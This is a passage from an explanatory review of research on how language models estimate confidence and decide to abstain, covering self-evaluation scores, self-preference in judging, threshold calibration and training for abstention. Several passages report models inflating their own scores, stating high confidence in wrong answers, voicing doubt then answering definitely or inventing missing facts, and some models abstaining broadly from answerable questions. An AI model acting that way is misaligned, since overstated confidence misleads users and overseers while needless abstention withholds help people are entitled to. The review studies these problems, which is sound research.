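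Ren and colleagues also combined their scores with self-critique, in which the model criticises its answer and then rewrites it. In their prompt's example, an answer says that John Hinckley Jr. assassinated Ronald Reagan, the critique points out that Reagan survived, and the rewritten answer says that Hinckley shot and wounded him. Rewriting raised PaLM-2's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 59.1% to 66.3% with Sample and Eval. They report that calibration improved as well, but in their own results calibration-AUC fell for all eight scores, meaning that the scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The full hybrid, for example, fell from 75.3% to 72.7%.

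They estimate that self-evaluation adds as much time as the original inference, or twice as much for the hybrid. But the hybrid can need fewer calls than Sample and Eval. With four distinct candidates, it needs one choosing call and one judging call after sampling, while Sample and Eval needs four judging calls. Each of these calls produces only one letter, so much of the computation goes into reading the prompts and writing four answers instead of one.

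### Whether models favour their own answers

A model may be a biased judge of its own work. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged their own samples more plausible, and that all their models could classify answers from smaller models more easily. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models score and refine their own output repeatedly. When GPT-4 translated from Yoruba into English, its initial scores for its translations were 8 points higher than a human rater's on a 25-point scale. After ten rounds the gap was almost 15 points, although the human rater saw no measurable improvement. This is a reason for caution about self-critique in particular, where the model may score changes as improvements when they don't help.

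Later work suggests that much of the apparent favouritism has other causes. A model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with independent estimates of quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a judge gave to voting for its own answer when a rival's was better. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a different model. The judges favoured the substitute almost as much. Their unreliability on questions they got wrong themselves, whoever wrote the answer, explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. But on TruthfulQA the three judges tested, all fairly small models, still showed a real preference of 9 to 12 percentage points for their own answers.

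A model's general bias towards its own answers matters less for selective generation than it may seem. All the answers come from the same model, so adding 0.1 to every score wouldn't change their ranking. The bias does harm if it raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones, or pushes so many scores towards 1 that they no longer separate the two. The finding that judges do poorly on questions they can't answer is more worrying than a general bias, because the system should abstain on those questions.

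Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, found the same crowding near 1 with Qwen3-8B on trivia questions. The model gave 24% of its wrong answers the maximum P(True), so no threshold could reject them without rejecting every answer. They argue that models are suggestible about subjects they know little about. A model might be 60% confident that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% confident that he was born in 1990. Their method generates such alternatives and divides the model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in the answer and the alternatives, here 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. They then average the result with a measure of how often repeated samples agree. On the trivia questions, this reduced calibration error by an average of 0.077 compared with the best existing method.

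*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports an even worse case. A model fine-tuned on human feedback judged 89.7% of its TruthfulQA answers to be true when only 41.9% were correct. Its P(True) had an AUROC of 0.427, which is worse than guessing.

### Self-assessment in newer models

Kapikiran and colleagues repeated the 2023 comparison using GPT-4.1 and four open models on TruthfulQA, MMLU (general knowledge) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). The table shows calibration-AUC in percent for three of the scores on two of the datasets. P(True) uses a single answer, while the other two use the best of four samples.

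| Model | TruthfulQA: normalised likelihood | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: hybrid with NOTA | MedMCQA: normalised likelihood | MedMCQA: P(True) | MedMCQA: hybrid with NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.7 | 70.8 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.2 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 73.9 | 50.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.5 | 73.1 | 60.6 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 61.4 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 66.9 | 66.6 |
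| Ministral-3-3B | 56.5 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 73.6 |

Across all three datasets, the full hybrid beat normalised likelihood in only 7 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Adding "None of the above" to Sample and Select gave a more consistent benefit, raising the calibration-AUC in 13 of the 15. Larger models gave more correct answers but were no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. GPT-4.1 was more than twice as accurate as Ministral on the medical questions, but Ministral's best score separated right from wrong answers more reliably.

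How well self-checking works seems to depend heavily on the type of question. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked models to check their own multiple-choice answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model achieved an AUROC of 0.886 with self-checking, compared with 0.555 for normalised likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, and two other models fell below 0.5. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it when it checks the answer. Misconceptions can't explain every failure, however, as self-checking also does poorly on questions about tables. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) on three models. One of them, a Gemini model, reached 0.812 when it stated its confidence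 as a number.

Results for recent commercial models on easy questions look much better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had models report P(True) as a number on 99 trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.959 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.920 for DeepSeek Flash, though these estimates rest on only eight and nine wrong answers, respectively. Rewording the request for a confidence score, while keeping the answer the same, moved the scores of 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

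A harder test is to predict whether the model will answer correctly before it has written anything. Yang and colleagues compared predictions made before and after the answer, using mathematics questions and a small Qwen model. They measured macro-F1, which shows how well a method separates questions the model can solve from those it can't, where 1 is perfect. Methods that saw only the question scored at most 0.57 without training. The lowest token probability in a written answer, which requires no self-evaluation, scored 0.76.

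Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested forecasts on open research problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and stated a probability for each. Its average forecast was 61.7% on the 87 that were valid and still open, but it resolved only nine of them (10.3%). The forecasts were badly calibrated but still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70.

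## From a confidence score to a decision to abstain

In their two papers, Ren and colleagues rank outputs but leave whoever deploys the model to pick a score, set a threshold on it and decide whether to train the model itself to abstain. The research on these choices comes from other groups.

### Which score to use

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared nearly 30 scores. They used four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one of news summaries, and ran a separate test on individual claims in generated biographies. Most of the results come from two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), places the area under the selective generation curve between those of a random and a perfect ranking:

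$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The five-answer example had an area of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for a random ranking and 0.87 for a perfect one, so its PRR is about 0.75. Unlike selective-AUC, the ratio doesn't rise just because the model is more accurate.

Many of the scores measure how much repeated answers to the same question disagree. The best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model answers a question several times, a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy of the groups:

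$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. If nine of ten answers name Shakespeare in various wordings and one names Marlowe, the entropy is 0.33. If the ten answers split five, three and two among three authors, it is 1.03. Grouping by meaning removes the problem that multiple wordings of one answer cause for sequence likelihood.

The table shows PRR for both models combined, by output length in characters. "Agreement between samples" is related to semantic entropy, but it measures how strongly the answers imply one another without sorting them into groups.

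| Score | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Output RMD | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.14 |
| Likelihood combined with MD | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

For very short answers, likelihood works as well as any other score and takes almost no extra computation. For longer answers, the sampling scores are clearly better, but they require several generations per question. They also fail to detect a misconception that the model repeats in every sample, because the semantic entropy is then zero.

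Both approaches in Ren and colleagues' papers do badly on this benchmark. The result for RMD agrees with the later tests on Llama and Gemma, although two of the researchers who ran those tests, Vazhentsev and Rvanova, also worked on this benchmark. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that their models were too small for P(True) to work. Size probably doesn't fully explain the result, since P(True) did clearly better than guessing on medical questions with the smallest model that Kapikiran and colleagues tested. Deployers would benefit from testing several scores on their actual task before choosing one.

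### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, showing it earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with *d* = 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the ratio of the penalty to the reward.

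The rule therefore needs calibrated probabilities, but RMD and the hybrid score are not probabilities. P(True) looks like one but can mislead. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had the model Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and judge each answer with P(True). They showed only the answers that scored above a threshold, and averaged the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. With raw scores, the system answered 71.0% of the questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. They then used 500 labelled answers to convert the scores to probabilities. With the same thresholds, the system answered 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The conversion didn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stayed at 0.779.

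An operator can also skip probabilities and choose a threshold directly from labelled examples. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this for any score that is higher for less reliable answers. The operator chooses a maximum error rate α for the answers shown, and a probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. The method then has six steps:

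1. Collect labelled questions like those the system will receive.
2. Let the model answer them, and record each answer's score and whether it is wrong.
3. Take a list of *K* candidate thresholds, fixed before anyone looks at the labels.
4. For each threshold *t*, count the answers with scores at or below it, *n*(*t*), and the wrong ones among them, *e*(*t*).
5. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
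6. Use the highest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

The simpler of their two bounds adds a safety margin to the observed error rate:

$$B(t) = \frac{e(t)}{n(t)} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2\,n(t)}}$$

Each bound fails with probability at most δ/*K*, so the chance that at least one of the *K* bounds fails is at most δ. Suppose there are ten thresholds, δ is 5% and the target error rate is 10%. If 40 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, the bound is 4% + 5.1% = 9.1%, so the threshold qualifies. If 20 of 500 are wrong, the observed error rate is still 4%, but the bound is 11.3%, so the threshold doesn't qualify. The other bound, the Clopper-Pearson bound, uses the exact binomial distribution. It is about 7% in the second case, so the threshold would qualify under it.

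Dong and Shinnou tested the method with semantic entropy on seven open models, splitting the data at random 100 times. Llama 3.1 8B got 11.5% of TriviaQA questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a target of 5% and the exact bound, it answered 71.6% of the questions and got 4.2% of those wrong. For Vicuna 7B, an older model, the method found no threshold at this target in 99 of the 100 splits.

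In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou departed from the proof by trying every observed score as a threshold and using δ instead of δ/*K*. They argued that the error rate changes almost steadily with the threshold. The guarantee covers all possible calibration sets together, including those that yield no threshold. When only a few sets yield one, those sets may understate the error rate by chance. For Vicuna 13B, 14 of 100 splits of a commonsense dataset yielded a threshold for the 5% target, and the error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%.

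A change in the inputs is a bigger danger, because the proof assumes that calibration questions and later questions come from the same distribution. If a system calibrated on trivia starts to receive medical questions, the bound still describes only its error rate on trivia. Dong and Shinnou did not test such a shift, but Terven and colleagues calibrated a filter on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. A threshold of 0.65 should keep the share of wrong answers below 35%, but the actual share was 23.0% on TriviaQA and 63.2% on NQ-Open. Their filter had no formal guarantee, but a threshold with one also depends on the distribution staying the same.

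Other methods from 2026 have not removed this limit. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar assumption, and *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no robustness to shift. Calibrating on a wider range of data may help. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a threshold set on pooled data exceeded a 10% error target in 3 of 27 tests, compared with 9 for a standard method that doesn't control this error rate. A distance score such as RMD might be useful here as an alarm, since its strongest results in the 2022 experiments were in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

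### Training a model to abstain

A developer can train a model to say "I don't know" instead of filtering its answers, but common ways of grading models discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and an abstention. In the rule above, that makes both *c* and the threshold zero, so guessing is the best policy however small the chance of success. A model asked for a stranger's birthday scores higher on average by naming any date than by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

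They propose that each test state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, which is 9 points when the threshold is 90%. (They give the penalty at 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model could then do well at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually has the same flaw as the tests, because the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and changed the reward to

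$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². At *p* = 0.6, an accurate confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

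A logarithmic penalty for inaccurate confidence lacks this second property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model could do better by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from some of the questions. With their reward, accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward, and calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the untrained model. This is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too wide for a 75% threshold to be a reliable guide to accuracy. Ranking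 improved less than calibration. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the answer's token probabilities in the model trained with the ordinary reward.

In their December 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues left training models to have better-calibrated sequence likelihoods to future work. Damani and colleagues have a related aim, but they calibrate the numerical confidence that a model states, not its sequence likelihood. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a model when its stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. Because a model that always repeats the same misconception could meet that target by stating high confidence, they also reward accuracy and calibration against the facts.

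Another option is to reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can cut wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Terven and colleagues compared this kind of training with a separate selector. In their scoring, a right answer gets 1 − τ, a wrong one gets −τ and an abstention gets 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* exceeds τ. They trained four variants of Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, the first three with this reward and the fourth with a fixed penalty. For the selector, they left the answering model unchanged and used 8,000 labelled answers to train an add-on that predicts whether an answer is right. The table shows results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

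| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

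On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where calibrated P(True) answered only two of 2,000 questions. On NQ-Open, every method scored below a system that never answers. The selector ranked those answers better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but it was calibrated on TriviaQA, and that calibration did not transfer well enough.

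The reinforcement learning results varied so much between training runs that none of the planned comparisons between variants was conclusive. They don't show that the approach fails in general, since each run used 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector. The model may also have learned little from the reward about abstaining. If it answers in every sampled attempt, the threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and the reduction cancels out when the algorithm compares the attempts.

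### Whether models abstain when they should

Models can also abstain without special training if the prompt allows it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether such abstentions follow the model's confidence. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence as the probability of its chosen answer, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%.

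To test whether confidence affects abstention, they altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that something related to confidence drives abstention. However, they had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the change may partly have acted directly on the tendency to abstain.

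Stating a threshold in the prompt also changed when the models abstained, but they didn't follow it accurately. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. Gemma barely adjusted to the stated threshold until Kumaran and colleagues reworded the prompt. An operator can't assume that a model told to "answer only if you are 75% sure" will apply a 75% threshold.

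Some questions call for abstention because they have no definite answer. For example, nobody can say how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing its weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises or missing information. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained correctly 24% less often on average than the versions without it. These two models often invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

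Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a claim about reasoning, but later papers report similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to do worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions of the same models did better at abstaining. This difference came mainly from four of the six pairs compared. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings. The problem may lie more in the final response than in the reasoning, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models can detect unsolvable problems even when they go on to answer them.

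Newer models differ widely in how often they abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on paired tasks in which an agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did at least as well at holding back as at acting. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. A high abstention rate on this test therefore reflects a model's general reluctance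 to answer more than its ability to notice that every option is wrong.
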